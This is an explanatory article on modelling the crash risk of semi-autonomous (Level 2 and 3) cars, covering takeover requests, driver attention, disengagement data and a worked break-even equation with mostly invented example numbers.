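# Modelling the Crash Risk of Semi-Autonomous Cars That Sometimes Need a Human to Take Over

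## The situation being modelled and the basic equation

A semi-autonomous car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself for long stretches but relies on a person in the driver's seat to act when its automation fails. Its safety depends on both, so excellent automation with an inattentive supervisor can be more dangerous than mediocre automation with an alert one. A crash-risk model estimates how many crashes the car and driver will have over a given distance and compares that number with the figure for people driving unaided. There is no standard model, only a family of related ones. The simplest needs little more than how often the automation fails dangerously and how often the person does not correct the failure.

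### Who does what at Level 2 and Level 3

Engineers and regulators describe driving automation on a scale from 0 to 5. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by the engineering standards body SAE International and usually called J3016 in the industry, defines the scale. Level 0 cars only give warnings or momentary help, while Level 5 cars never need a human driver. The models discussed here cover Levels 2 and 3, where the automation does most of the driving and a person remains the safeguard.

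Level 2, or supervised automation, covers cars that steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road throughout. In its summary chart of the levels, SAE International (2021) tells drivers, "You must constantly supervise these support features", and requires them to steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety demands it. The driver also remains legally responsible under the UN regulation on driver control assistance systems, the type of Level 2 equipment now spreading through the market, because these systems assist with the driving task and do not take it over.

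At Level 3, or conditional automation, the car drives itself under set conditions, such as on an approved motorway in good weather, and the driver may look away but must take over when asked. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor", while at Level 3 the system drives and the person must be available on request. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade body, also says that a Level 3 driver has no obligation to monitor the road or supervise the automation. However, SAE's table of roles, reproduced in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*, requires the Level 3 user to respond to evident vehicle failures as well as requests from the car.

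These definitions describe the duties of the car and the driver but not how well either performs them, so a model needs another source for that information.

Level 2 matters far more than Level 3 at present. Mercedes-Benz sold the only Level 3 system available to US drivers, Drive Pilot, which worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, in clear daylight, at up to 40 mph, according to Jacobs in *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now*. Mercedes left it out of the revised S-Class in 2026, and BMW is dropping its Level 3 system from the revised 7 Series. S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) attributes both decisions to high cost, weak demand, narrow operating conditions and slow regulation, with the manufacturer liable whenever Level 3 is active. Mercedes has postponed Level 3 rather than abandoned it, and Auto.cz's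 *Drive Pilot předběhl dobu, připouští Mercedes-Benz* describes plans for a version that would work at up to 130 km/h, with no firm date. Meanwhile both companies are selling more capable Level 2 systems, which can be used in many more places and leave the driver responsible. A model of the cars now on the road therefore has to deal mostly with how well drivers supervise the system.

### Two ways for control to pass to the driver

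Control can pass to the driver because the car requests it, or because the driver notices that something is wrong and intervenes. In a comment below *The Handoff Problem (Updated)* (2026), a blog post comparing Tesla's and Waymo's approaches, its author called the first a positive handoff and the second a negative handoff.

A takeover request is a warning, by sound, light or vibration, that the driver must take control. The car can issue one only if the automation has detected the problem. If the software mistakes a stray line on the road for a lane marking and steers towards a barrier, for example, the driver gets no warning and has to notice the danger unaided. An undetected failure that would end in a crash unless the driver intervened is called a silent failure. Level 3 cars rely on takeover requests because the driver may be reading. Level 2 cars also give warnings, but their drivers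 are there mainly to handle failures that come without one.

A car that requests help a mile before roadworks it cannot handle has correctly detected its own limits, so the blog's author goes too far in saying that the computer is wrong in both cases. Not every request involves danger, either. Some cars can slow to a stop in their lane if nobody responds, so an ignored request may only cause a delay. The models therefore count only critical failures, which are errors or limits of the automation that end in a crash if nobody acts.

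Real events can be hard to classify even with that definition. The same post quotes Raffi Krikorian, who once ran Uber's self-driving-car division, on a crash in his own Tesla. The car was turning under automation when the steering wheel jerked one way, then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and the car hit a wall. Krikorian wrote that he did not know exactly what the system was doing or why. If the car was already heading for the wall, this was a critical failure that a skilled and well-informed driver did not manage to correct. If the car would have completed the turn, his intervention caused the crash. A model needs to account for both possibilities, as the equation below does.

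### Why Google gave up on handing control back

Google once planned to sell a car of this kind. *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, describes a trial that began in the fall of 2012. Google employees who volunteered drove Lexus cars to the freeway, merged by hand, settled into a lane and switched on the automation for the freeway part of their commute. Google told them that the technology was at an early stage and that they had to pay attention all the time. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew that cameras were recording them.

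The volunteers liked it, and one woman found that she had the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they did not keep their promise. One man turned round to search the back seat for his laptop, to charge his phone, while the car was doing 65 mph. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reports that Waymo later showed journalists videos of users napping, putting on make-up and handling their phones at up to 56 mph. Two former engineers told the reporter John Markoff that employees had climbed into the back seat, and out of an open window, while the car was moving (*Robot cars can't count on people*, Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, 2017).

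Waymo's chief executive, John Krafcik, told reporters that the company gave up on the design, which relied on continuous supervision, a couple of days after the napping incident. After watching the videos, the company also judged that a system that alerted drivers to take over would be unsafe because, in Krafcik's words, "they have lost contextual awareness". Someone who has been asleep or on the phone can grab the wheel when a chime sounds without knowing what is in the next lane. Google turned instead to cars that would need no human intervention.

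This episode is vivid but thin evidence. Google published no count of drivers, hours or lapses. Krafcik's company told Reuters that the filmed tests took place in 2013, but had dated them to 2012 in an earlier post. The company also had a commercial reason to tell the story, since by 2017 it was competing with firms that sold supervised systems. The episode still matters because the conditions favoured good behaviour. The drivers were employees of the developer, warned in advance, bound by a written promise and on camera, and ordinary owners have fewer reasons to stay alert. The trial gives no number that a model could use, but it does show that a model cannot assume drivers watch the road because they have agreed to.

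### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had predicted this difficulty thirty years earlier in *Ironies of Automation*. She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and flight decks, where engineers had automated normal operation and kept a person on hand for everything else. She argued that designers who regard the operator as unreliable automate everything they can and leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks are usually watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

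People are bad at monitoring. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is not working, and an operator who has seen the system run acceptably for a long time will not be checking. Monitoring is also awkward in principle. The plant uses a computer because it does the job better than the operator, yet the operator must judge whether it is doing the job properly.

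Manual skill fades without practice, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy at taking over, just when the abnormal state of the plant demands more skill than usual. Knowledge of the current situation also takes time to build up, so an operator who must act at once has minimal information. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

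She concluded that the most successful automated systems, those that rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. She rejected the idea of making failures more frequent to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. She saw no useful role for a person in failures that unfold within a few seconds. The response had to be automatic, and if that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, nobody should build the process.

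A supervising driver has more to look at than an operator watching a steady dial, so the half-hour figure should not be treated as a measurement of drivers. In other respects, cars are the harder case. In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, presenting a paper he had written with Steve Casner and Ed Hutchins, Norman (2016) repeated Bainbridge's warning for partly automated cars. He pointed out that airline pilots are highly trained and, at cruising altitude, have miles of air beneath them, which gives them time to work out what has happened. Drivers have little training and may have only a fraction of a second. Bainbridge identified the ways in which a human backup fails: inattention, lost skill, and too little time to understand the situation. She did not estimate how often these failures occur, which requires a quantitative model.

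### Rates, conditional probability and the equation

Crash risk is normally expressed as a rate, the number of crashes divided by the distance driven. If a thousand cars drive 10,000 miles each and have 20 crashes in total, the rate is 20 per ten million miles, or 2 per million miles. Dividing by distance makes it possible to compare a small fleet with a large one, or automated driving with manual driving, provided that "crash" is defined the same way for both.

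The model also needs a conditional probability, which is the probability of one event given that another has happened. Here, it is the probability that the driver fails to avert a crash given that the automation has just made a dangerous error. This may be quite large, even though the chance of such a failure in any particular mile is tiny because in nearly every mile there is nothing to avert. Only the conditional probability measures how good the driver is as a backup.

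Four symbols are enough to begin with:

- λ (lambda), the critical failure rate, is the number of critical failures per million miles driven with the automation on.
- q, the miss probability, is the probability that the driver does not prevent the crash, given a critical failure.
- s stands for other crashes: crashes per million miles with the automation on that do not start with a critical failure. A truck running into the back of the car belongs here, and so does a crash that the driver causes by a needless or clumsy intervention.
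- m, the manual crash rate, is the number of crashes per million miles when a person drives the same roads without the automation.

Suppose that cars drive M million miles with the automation on. They will have about λM critical failures. Each of these ends in a crash unless the driver prevents it, which is part of the definition of a critical failure, so a fraction q of them become crashes, giving λqM. Another sM crashes happen for other reasons. Adding the two and dividing by the distance M gives

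crash rate with the automation on = λq + s

The central term is the product λq, which *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Osyk, 2019) also used for test vehicles with a safety driver. The equation holds even if failures depend on one another or are unevenly spread over the miles, because averages still add. Krikorian's crash could be counted under either λq or s, depending on the interpretation of what happened, and the total is the same as long as it is counted only once.

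The miss probability q must be an average over failures, not over miles or hours. In an invented example, half of the miles are on open motorway, with 20 critical failures per million miles, of which a bored driver misses 10%. The other half are in roadworks, with 180 per million miles, of which a wary driver misses 1%. Over a million miles there are 10 failures on the open road and 90 in the roadworks, leading to an expected 1 and 0.9 crashes respectively. The overall failure rate is 100 per million miles, and the true q is 1.9%. Averaging the two miss probabilities by distance would give 5.5% and predict almost three times too many crashes. Averaging by distance can just as easily predict too few, if failures are concentrated where the driver is least prepared.

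For the same reason, q is not the fraction of time the driver spends looking away. An attentive driver may still react too late or wrongly, and a takeover request may alert an inattentive one in time to avoid a crash.

### When supervised driving is worse than manual driving

Driving with the automation on is worse than manual driving when λq + s is greater than m. Subtracting s from both sides and dividing by λ gives the break-even condition:

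supervised driving is worse when q > (m − s)/λ

The right-hand side is the limit on the share of critical failures the driver can miss if the automation is to be safer than manual driving. It shrinks as the automation fails more often or as other crashes become more frequent. If s is at least as large as m, even a driver who catches every critical failure cannot make the automation safer than manual driving. If λ is smaller than m − s, the limit exceeds 1, and the automation is safer than manual driving even with nobody watching.

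The running example uses invented numbers: m = 2 crashes per million miles, λ = 100 critical failures per million miles and s = 0. Setting s to zero favours the automation, because it assumes that no other road user ever hits the car and no driver takes over clumsily. The limit on q is then 2/100, or 2%, so the driver must catch 98 of every 100 critical failures to match manual driving.

| Critical failures caught, of every 100 | Miss probability q | Crashes per million miles | Compared with manual driving |
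|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1% | 1 | half |
| 98 | 2% | 2 | equal |
| 95 | 5% | 5 | 2.5 times |
| 90 | 10% | 10 | 5 times |

*Running example with invented numbers: λ = 100, s = 0, m = 2.*

Under the less generous assumption that s = 1, half the manual crash rate, the driver can miss no more than one failure in a hundred.

The car in this example would seem very good to its owner. A rate of 100 critical failures per million miles is one every 10,000 miles. At an average of 50 mph, that is one every 200 hours of driving, or 400 of Bainbridge's half-hours. An owner who drives 10,000 automated miles a year and catches 95% of the failures would meet about one failure a year and crash about once in 20 years, compared with about once in 50 years for the manual driver in the example. A person couldn't learn either crash rate from experience, and an owner who remembers years of successful driving, with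 perhaps one fright in each, has every reason to think the car superb. The difference would be clear in a fleet of 100,000 such owners, who would have about 5,000 crashes a year instead of the 2,000 expected with manual driving.

Is m = 2 a reasonable round figure? For the United States as a whole, yes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) estimates 6,180,241 police-reported crashes over 3,294,031 million vehicle miles, which works out at 1.88 per million miles. Other ways of counting give higher values. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, and the NSC, the US National Safety Council, lists 10.945 million vehicles in those same crashes, or about 3.3 per million miles. It also estimates that there were 13.1 million crashes if one includes those that never reached the police, which is about 4 per million miles. With m = 4, and everything else in the example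 unchanged, the driver would have to catch 96 failures in 100 instead of 98. That is easier, though still a great deal to ask of someone who has had nothing to do for 200 hours. (A national average over all roads is also not necessarily the fair comparison for a car that uses its automation mainly on motorways, a matter for the later comparison with crash records.)

The equation works for fatal crashes, injury crashes or all crashes, but λ, s and m must all refer to the same kind. In 2024, about 72% of police-reported crashes damaged property but injured nobody, and there were 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles. Comparing all potentially damaging failures with the manual rate of fatal crashes would greatly overstate the relative risk of automation, and comparing only potentially fatal failures with the manual rate of all crashes would greatly understate it.

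The break-even condition treats λ and q as independent. If Bainbridge was right, lowering λ may worsen q, because a car that fails less often gives its driver less practice and less reason to watch. In the running example, cutting λ from 100 to 50 doubles the share of failures the driver can miss at break-even, from 2% to 4%, but this brings no benefit if the driver's actual miss probability also doubles. Whether this happens, and how strongly, depends on the values we can justify for each part of the model. The next three sections set values for λ, the driver's attention and the takeover delay in turn.

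## Setting the failure rate of the automation

Nobody can count critical failures directly, because the driver of a supervised car usually prevents the crash and the only trace left is that the driver took over. Developers, regulators and owners therefore record disengagements, which are switches from automation to driver for any reason. Setting the failure rate λ mostly means estimating how many disengagements prevented a crash.

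### Why a disengagement is not a critical failure

Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Full Self-Driving likes trains a bit too much*, reported a driver's account of a Tesla that failed to stop at an active railway crossing and nearly drove into a train. The car was using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, Tesla's Level 2 system. If the account is accurate, this disengagement involved a critical failure.

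Many other disengagements happen when there is no crash to prevent. A driver may take over to use a different exit, or because the car feels too close to a truck. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee, Jha and colleagues describe driver-initiated disengagements as cautionary. Some critical failures also occur without a disengagement, because a driver who doesn't notice the failure crashes with the automation still on.

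Let d be the number of disengagements per million miles, and p the share of them that averted a crash. Drivers then avert pd critical failures per million miles. By the definition of q they also avert λ(1 − q), so

λ = pd/(1 − q)

If drivers catch at least 95% of critical failures, dividing by 1 − q raises the estimate by about 5% at most. The estimate depends far more on p, which could lie almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Logs don't record p because it depends on what would have happened if the driver had done nothing.

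### Simulating what would have happened

Banerjee and colleagues describe a crash in Mountain View, California, that is hard to classify. A Waymo prototype's software chose to yield to a pedestrian at an intersection, but the car did not stop. The test driver took over as a precaution and braked, and a car changing lanes behind it hit the prototype's rear. As with Krikorian's crash, whether this one belongs under s or λq depends on what the car would have done without the driver.

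Developers can use simulation to estimate how likely the car was to crash if the driver had not taken over. They take the car's recording of the seconds before the takeover and rebuild the scene, with the position and speed of every vehicle and pedestrian. They then delete the driver's intervention and let the driving software carry on from that point. A model of human behaviour has to control the other road users, because their recorded movements after the takeover were reactions to a car that braked. The developers run the scene many times with slightly different reactions and count the runs that end in a collision.

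Simulation gives each disengagement a probability of having averted a crash, and the sum of these probabilities estimates the number of critical failures averted. Suppose a car has three disengagements in 10,000 miles, with simulated collision probabilities of 0, 0.1 and 0.9. These add up to one critical failure, or 100 per million miles, whereas counting every disengagement as a failure would give 300.

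The estimate of the failure rate λ depends heavily on the model of driver behaviour. If the simulated drivers always brake promptly, λ comes out too low, and if they never react, it comes out too high. Outsiders can seldom check the estimate, because the developer holds both the recordings and the software.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, used a proxy that needs no simulated traffic. They compared their camera-based driving model's steering and speed with a human driver's in the same recording, and counted a failure when either differed by more than a set threshold. But software can differ from a human driver without being about to crash, so the resulting rate is not λ.

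### California's disengagement reports

California requires companies that test automated cars on its public roads to report their disengagements every year and their accidents within ten business days. Banerjee and colleagues analysed the reports for September 2014 to November 2016, which cover 144 cars from 12 manufacturers. The cars drove 1,116,605 miles with the automation on and had 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents. Each car had a test driver ready to take over.

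The average is one disengagement every 210 miles, or about 4,800 per million miles, but the rate varied widely between companies. Mercedes-Benz and Bosch together had 64% of the disengagements in 0.4% of the miles, or about one every 1.3 miles. Waymo drove 95% of the miles and had one disengagement every 2,285 miles.

Banerjee and colleagues attributed 64% of the disengagements to the machine-learning software, mostly to errors in perceiving the surroundings and less often to poor decisions. Most of the rest came from faults in the computing hardware or ordinary software. They also found that disengagements per mile fell steeply as cars accumulated distance, with a correlation of −0.87 between the logarithm of disengagements per mile and the logarithm of cumulative miles.

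Their comparison with human drivers is much weaker. They concluded that a human driver was 15 to 4,000 times less likely to have an accident over the same distance. The upper figure comes from GM Cruise, which had 14 accidents in about 10,000 miles. They assumed that human drivers crash once every 500,000 miles, but they note that the statistics behind this rate covered only highways and freeways. Companies testing cars had to report any collision on any road, and the vehicles met at a relative speed below 10 mph in more than 80% of the test-car accidents.

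The same records show one accident for every 127 disengagements, but this ratio is not a reliable estimate of q. Including precautionary disengagements makes it too low, and including accidents in which the car was hit from behind through no failure of its own makes it too high. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

The reports have other defects. Each company decides what counts as a technology failure or a threat to safe operation, so companies may underreport, and Banerjee and colleagues could not estimate by how much. Bosch and GM Cruise classed all their disengagements as planned tests. Some companies may have tested in harder conditions than others, and not all recorded the weather. Volkswagen reported a driver reaction time of nearly four hours. The records are good evidence that early prototypes needed less intervention as testing went on, but they do not provide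 a value of λ, least of all for a car sold to the public today.

### Figures from supervised consumer cars

The best-known failure figures for cars that people can buy come from volunteers. Tesla owners log problems on the car's screen during a drive (Fortune, 2025), and a website, the FSD Community Tracker, publishes the totals. The website defines a disengagement as critical if the driver takes over to avoid an accident or to stop the car from running a red light, driving on the wrong side of the road or doing anything else unsafe. Disengagements for a wrong lane or an awkward merge are non-critical.

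According to *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, on Dominik Roth's blog, the tracker's figure for version 14 of FSD in June 2026 was about 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, compared with 395 for version 13.2.9. One every 1,950 miles is 513 per million miles. λ should be lower, because an error that prompts a critical disengagement, such as running a red light, does not always end in a crash. If one in five of these disengagements averted a crash, λ would be about 100, the invented value in the running example. The one in five is also an assumption, and the true share could be much higher or lower.

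The samples are small. According to Electrek, the data for version 13.2.9 covered 40,000 miles. At one critical disengagement every 340 to 395 miles, that is only 100 to 120 events, a count that chance alone can shift by about 20% either way. For version 14.1, the tracker showed 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure appeared to fall sharply when version 14.2 reached far more cars. Roth's blog attributes most of this apparent fall to a handful of unusually clean drives by early users, because the share of drives without a critical disengagement barely changed.

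A long run without a failure is also weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it seems. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the chance of having none in M million miles is e^(−λM). With λ = 100, about 8% of cars would cover 25,000 miles without a critical failure. InsideEVs' *Critics Slam Tesla's Gamification Of FSD As Driver Hits 25,000-Mile Streak* describes an owner who drove that far without disengaging FSD. Among many thousands of owners, some would do this even at this failure rate.

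Tesla also displays these streaks to its drivers, and critics fear this leads owners to leave the system on when they would otherwise take over. The article describes workarounds that preserve a streak, such as pressing the park button to regain control, which owners report doing at highway speeds. A falling count of disengagements may therefore partly reflect changes in driver behavior. The tracker's volunteers are also not typical owners, since Roth's blog found data for 387 of them and most were experienced and enthusiastic users.

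Tesla has far better data, but does not publish its disengagement figures. In November 2026 it announced that version 15 had improved "the critical intervention rate by 25x". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) notes that the company defined neither a critical intervention nor the baseline. Nedelea also noted the missing baseline in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto*. Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that version 15 was 25 times safer than version 14 across the fleet. If λ in the running example fell by that factor, from 100 to 4, the share of failures that the driver could miss at break-even would rise from 2% to 50%. An improvement of that size could change the whole assessment, but nobody outside Tesla can check the claim.

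Tesla Mag's *Une collision grave tous les 9,7 millions de km* reports Tesla's published count of 1,579 collisions that set off an airbag or another restraint over 9.48 billion miles with FSD on. That is roughly one collision per 3,000 critical disengagements at the tracker's rate for version 14. This ratio is no better an estimate of q than California's one in 127, and it excludes milder crashes.

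### Announced and silent failures

The value of λ says nothing about whether the driver gets a warning. Warning coverage, c, is the share of critical failures that the car detects and announces in time. A fraction c of the failures then come with a takeover request and the remaining 1 − c are silent. If q(announced) and q(silent) are the driver's miss probabilities in the two cases, the crashes that start with a critical failure number

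λ[c·q(announced) + (1 − c)·q(silent)]

per million miles. The expression in square brackets is the overall q of the basic equation, and the other crashes, s, still have to be added.

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) say silent failures are probably more common than announced ones in Level 2 cars, but they give no count. The nearest thing to a measured c comes from California, where Banerjee and colleagues found that the car started 48% of disengagements on average. The figure was 47% for Mercedes-Benz, 50% for Waymo and 54% for Nissan, but 98% for Tesla's test cars and 100% for Volkswagen's. These percentages cover all disengagements, most of which were probably not critical. Including failures such as a frozen computer, which is easy for the car to detect but may be harmless on an empty road, would make the figure too high as an estimate of c. But a cautious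 test driver may take over before the car has time to give a warning, which would make it too low.

The running example uses c = 0.5, an invented round number that is consistent with these data. Of its 100 critical failures per million miles, 50 are announced and 50 are silent. At break-even, the driver can miss two in total. A driver who catches every announced failure can therefore miss up to 4% of the silent ones, and a driver who misses 1% of the announced failures can miss up to 3% of the silent ones. Drivers have to notice silent failures unaided, so q(silent) is likely to be larger than q(announced).

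### When failures cluster

So far λ has been a single number, which assumes that failures are equally likely everywhere on the road. Hecker and colleagues conjectured that driving software fails more often in heavy traffic, at complex intersections, and in bad weather or poor light. They trained a second model to use the camera images and the car's speed and steering to predict whether the driving model would fail within the next two seconds. They report that it learned to do this, which would be impossible if failures were unrelated to the scene. Their driving software was simple, and they counted departures from human driving as failures, rather than crashes. The result therefore supports the idea that the failure rate depends on driving conditions, but it doesn't provide a rate for any car on sale.

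The failure rate also depends on the type of road. An earlier Fortune (2025) article, from January, reported that when the tracker's data was limited to city streets, the software of the time went only 40 miles between critical interventions. A rate measured mostly on motorways would be far too low for a driver who uses the system in town.

Clustered failures are more harmful when the conditions that cause them also hinder the driver. Low sun can dazzle both the driver and the camera, and a parked van can hide a pedestrian from both until the pedestrian steps out. In the following invented example, 90% of the miles are in clear conditions and 10% are in rain or glare.

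| Conditions | Share of miles | Critical failures per million miles | Miss probability | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 50 | 1% | 0.5 |
| Rain or glare | 10% | 550 | 8% | 44 |
| All miles | 100% | 100 | 4.85% of failures | 4.85 |

*Invented numbers, with s = 0 and the same overall λ = 100 as the running example.*

Suppose an analyst measures the average failure rate and the average miss probability separately. The first is 100 per million miles, and the second, averaged over the miles driven, is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 8%, or 1.7%. Multiplying them gives 1.7 crashes per million miles, slightly below the manual rate of 2. The correct rate is the average of the products, 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 44, or 4.85 crashes per million miles, more than twice the manual rate. In general, the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures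 how much the two quantities rise and fall together. Here the covariance is 3.15 crashes per million miles, the difference between the two results.

The basic equation still holds with q = 4.85%, the average over failures, but an experiment that tests drivers mainly in fine weather will not measure that average. It is safer to calculate λq for each set of conditions and average the results, weighted by distance, with a separate c for each if the car detects its failures less reliably in the rain. Separate figures also let the model account for changes in driving conditions. If the share of miles in rain or glare doubled to 20%, λ would rise by half, from 100 to 150, but crashes would almost double, to 9.2 per million miles. The manual crash rate must cover the same mix of conditions, since people also crash more in the rain.

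The covariance can be negative, as in the earlier example of roadworks, where the automation failed more often but the driver was warier, so multiplying the averages overstated the risk. California's records do not show which effect is stronger for ordinary owners, because some manufacturers left out the weather and all of them paid their test drivers to stay alert.

### A detailed model of road hazards

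*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) took the idea of separate conditions much further. Its model calculates how often road hazards and automation errors combine to cause an accident. At any moment the car is in one of eight states, defined by whether it is at an intersection or between intersections, whether it is driving faster or slower than 15 metres per second (about 34 mph), and whether it faces a hazard that requires braking.

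The car stays in each state for a random time and then moves to another. Popov and colleagues estimated the rates of these moves from recordings of human drivers on multi-lane roads. In the four states with a hazard, the automation may detect it in time, detect it late, or miss it. Some hazards resolve themselves, for instance because the car in front speeds up again. Others end in an accident, which counts as serious in the model if the car was driving fast and minor if slowly.

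Popov and colleagues varied the quality of the automation and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours, slightly more than a year of non-stop driving. They first assumed that the car always responds correctly to a hazard it detects immediately, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of initially overlooking each hazard. The probability of a serious accident was then about 0.1%, and it fell tenfold when they cut the chance of overlooking a hazard to 1 in 10,000. Next they assumed perfect perception and let the driving policy, the part of the software that decides how to respond, fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour in the hazardous states. The probability of a serious accident rose to 1.2%. When they combined both kinds of error, the result depended almost entirely on how often the driving policy failed after the car had detected a hazard in time.

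Popov and colleagues' main result is therefore that wrong responses to hazards the car has seen matter more than hazards it overlooks. This result depends on the inputs. A probability per hazard and a rate per hour are not directly comparable, and Popov and colleagues call their perception figures very optimistic. The accident probability rose in proportion to the chance of overlooking a hazard, so a 1 in 100 chance of overlooking one would give a serious accident probability of about 1%, nearly as high as the 1.2% from the driving policy.

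The model has no human driver to take over, so its accident rate corresponds to λ, not λq. At 60 km/h, the average speed Popov and colleagues suggest, 9,100 hours is about 340,000 miles, and a 1.2% probability over that distance gives a λ of about 0.035 serious accidents per million miles. This low value results from the failure rates they assumed, not from measurements of any car. The eight states do not include weather or light. In the combined experiments, the chance of overlooking a hazard is the same in all four hazardous states, although Popov and colleagues acknowledge that especially hazardous surroundings may also be harder to perceive. Adding a driver to the model would require a separate miss probability for each hazardous state, because a single average would repeat the error in the rain-and-glare example.

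## Setting the driver's attention and skill

In any driving conditions, the miss probability depends on whether the driver is paying attention when the automation fails and on how well the driver then handles the car. The model represents attention as the attentive share A, the fraction of automated driving time in which the driver is watching the road and ready to act. A modeller can treat A as a constant, let the driver drift in and out of attention, or let attention decline during a drive or as the automation proves reliable. The model needs a separate term for skill because an attentive driver can still respond badly.

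### A fixed attentive share

The simplest model gives A one value for all automated driving. If q(attentive) and q(inattentive) are the miss probabilities in the two states, the overall miss probability is

q = A·q(attentive) + (1 − A)·q(inattentive)

Announced and silent failures each need their own version of this equation, because a takeover request can get an inattentive driver's attention. In the running example, A = 0.8, and an attentive driver misses 1% of silent failures while an inattentive one misses 50%. All three numbers are invented. The driver then misses 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%, of silent failures, well above the 4% limit at break-even. The driver is inattentive only a fifth of the time, but 93% of the misses happen then, so the result depends far more on A and q(inattentive) than on how good the driver is when attentive.

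Researchers usually estimate attention from where drivers look. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies that compared Level 2 automation with manual driving. Nineteen of the studies were on real roads and 22 were in simulators, with 1,482 people in total. Drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do something unrelated to driving when the automation was on. Not every study agreed, and one found slightly longer glances at the car's touchscreen but no increase in the total time spent looking away. The pooled results are standardised differences between the two modes, so they show the direction of the change but don't give a value for A.

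*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026), a simulator study, suggests that drivers' attention depends heavily on what else they have to do. Cai and colleagues tracked the eyes of 34 drivers who used a Level 3 system and had no other task. The share of time the drivers spent looking outside did not differ significantly between automated and manual driving (p = 0.506). They looked more at a dashboard tablet during automated driving, but it displayed the speed limit, upcoming roadworks and how well the car could perceive its surroundings, so these glances were not necessarily lapses. The measure of looking outside also included the landscape on either side, so it does not distinguish watching the traffic from looking at the scenery.

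They contrast their design with earlier work in which drivers did have other tasks. They also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues, in which drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. By that measure, even manual drivers look away from the road about a quarter of the time, and the manual crash rate m already includes any crashes this causes.

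A fixed share doesn't capture when lapses happen or how long they last. The timing matters because q is an average over failures, so the equation should use the value of A at the moments when the automation fails, which may differ from its value over the whole drive.

### Attention that comes and goes

A driver who is attentive 80% of the time (A = 0.8) could be inattentive for one second in every five or for twelve consecutive minutes in every hour. A driver with one-second lapses will notice almost any failure within a second or two, while one with twelve-minute lapses may not notice it at all. A two-state model captures this difference by setting separate average lengths for attentive and inattentive spells.

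If attentive spells average 40 seconds and inattentive spells average 10, the driver is attentive for a fraction A = 40/(40 + 10) = 0.8 of the time. The switching rates give the same result. An attentive driver loses attention at a rate of 1/40 per second, and an inattentive driver regains it at a rate of 1/10 per second. Over a long drive, the driver must lose attention as often as they regain it, so A/40 = (1 − A)/10, which again gives A = 0.8.

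The standard version assumes that the chance of switching in the next second does not depend on how long the spell has already lasted. An inattentive driver then stays inattentive for at least another t seconds with probability e^(−t/10). If a silent failure leaves 5 seconds to prevent the crash, the probability that the driver is inattentive for all 5 is 0.2 × e^(−0.5), or about 12%. Longer or shorter spells change this figure greatly, even when A stays the same.

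| Average attentive spell | Average inattentive spell | Attentive share A | Chance of being inattentive for the whole 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1 second | 0.8 | 0.1% |
| 40 seconds | 10 seconds | 0.8 | 12% |
| 400 seconds | 100 seconds | 0.8 | 19% |

*Invented numbers. The middle row is the running example.*

These percentages are minimum values for q(silent), because a driver who looks up with one second left will probably crash anyway. The response time is part of the takeover delay.

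Data on drivers' glances show how the two-state model can mislead. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) filmed 30 drivers who supervised an automated Volvo on a test track for half an hour, with no reminders to watch the road. The drivers looked at the road ahead 78.8% of the time, almost exactly the value of A in the running example, and looked away 566 times an hour. These figures imply that they looked away for an average of 1.3 seconds at a time and watched the road for about 5 seconds between glances. If gaze were the same as attention, such a driver would be near the top row of the table and would hardly ever miss a failure through inattention.

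A few glances were much longer than the average. Three of the 30 drivers looked away for more than 18 seconds at some point in the half-hour, including one who looked at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. If glance lengths followed the exponential distribution of the two-state model, only about one driver in 2,000 would look away for more than 18 seconds in that time. The model needs either a third state for long lapses, such as drowsiness, or different spell lengths for different drivers.

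Long lapses in attention matter out of proportion to their number, because a failure is more likely to begin during a long lapse than a short one. Suppose that nine lapses in ten last 2 seconds and the tenth lasts 82. The average lapse is 10 seconds, but a driver who is inattentive when a failure begins will remain inattentive for another 34 seconds on average.

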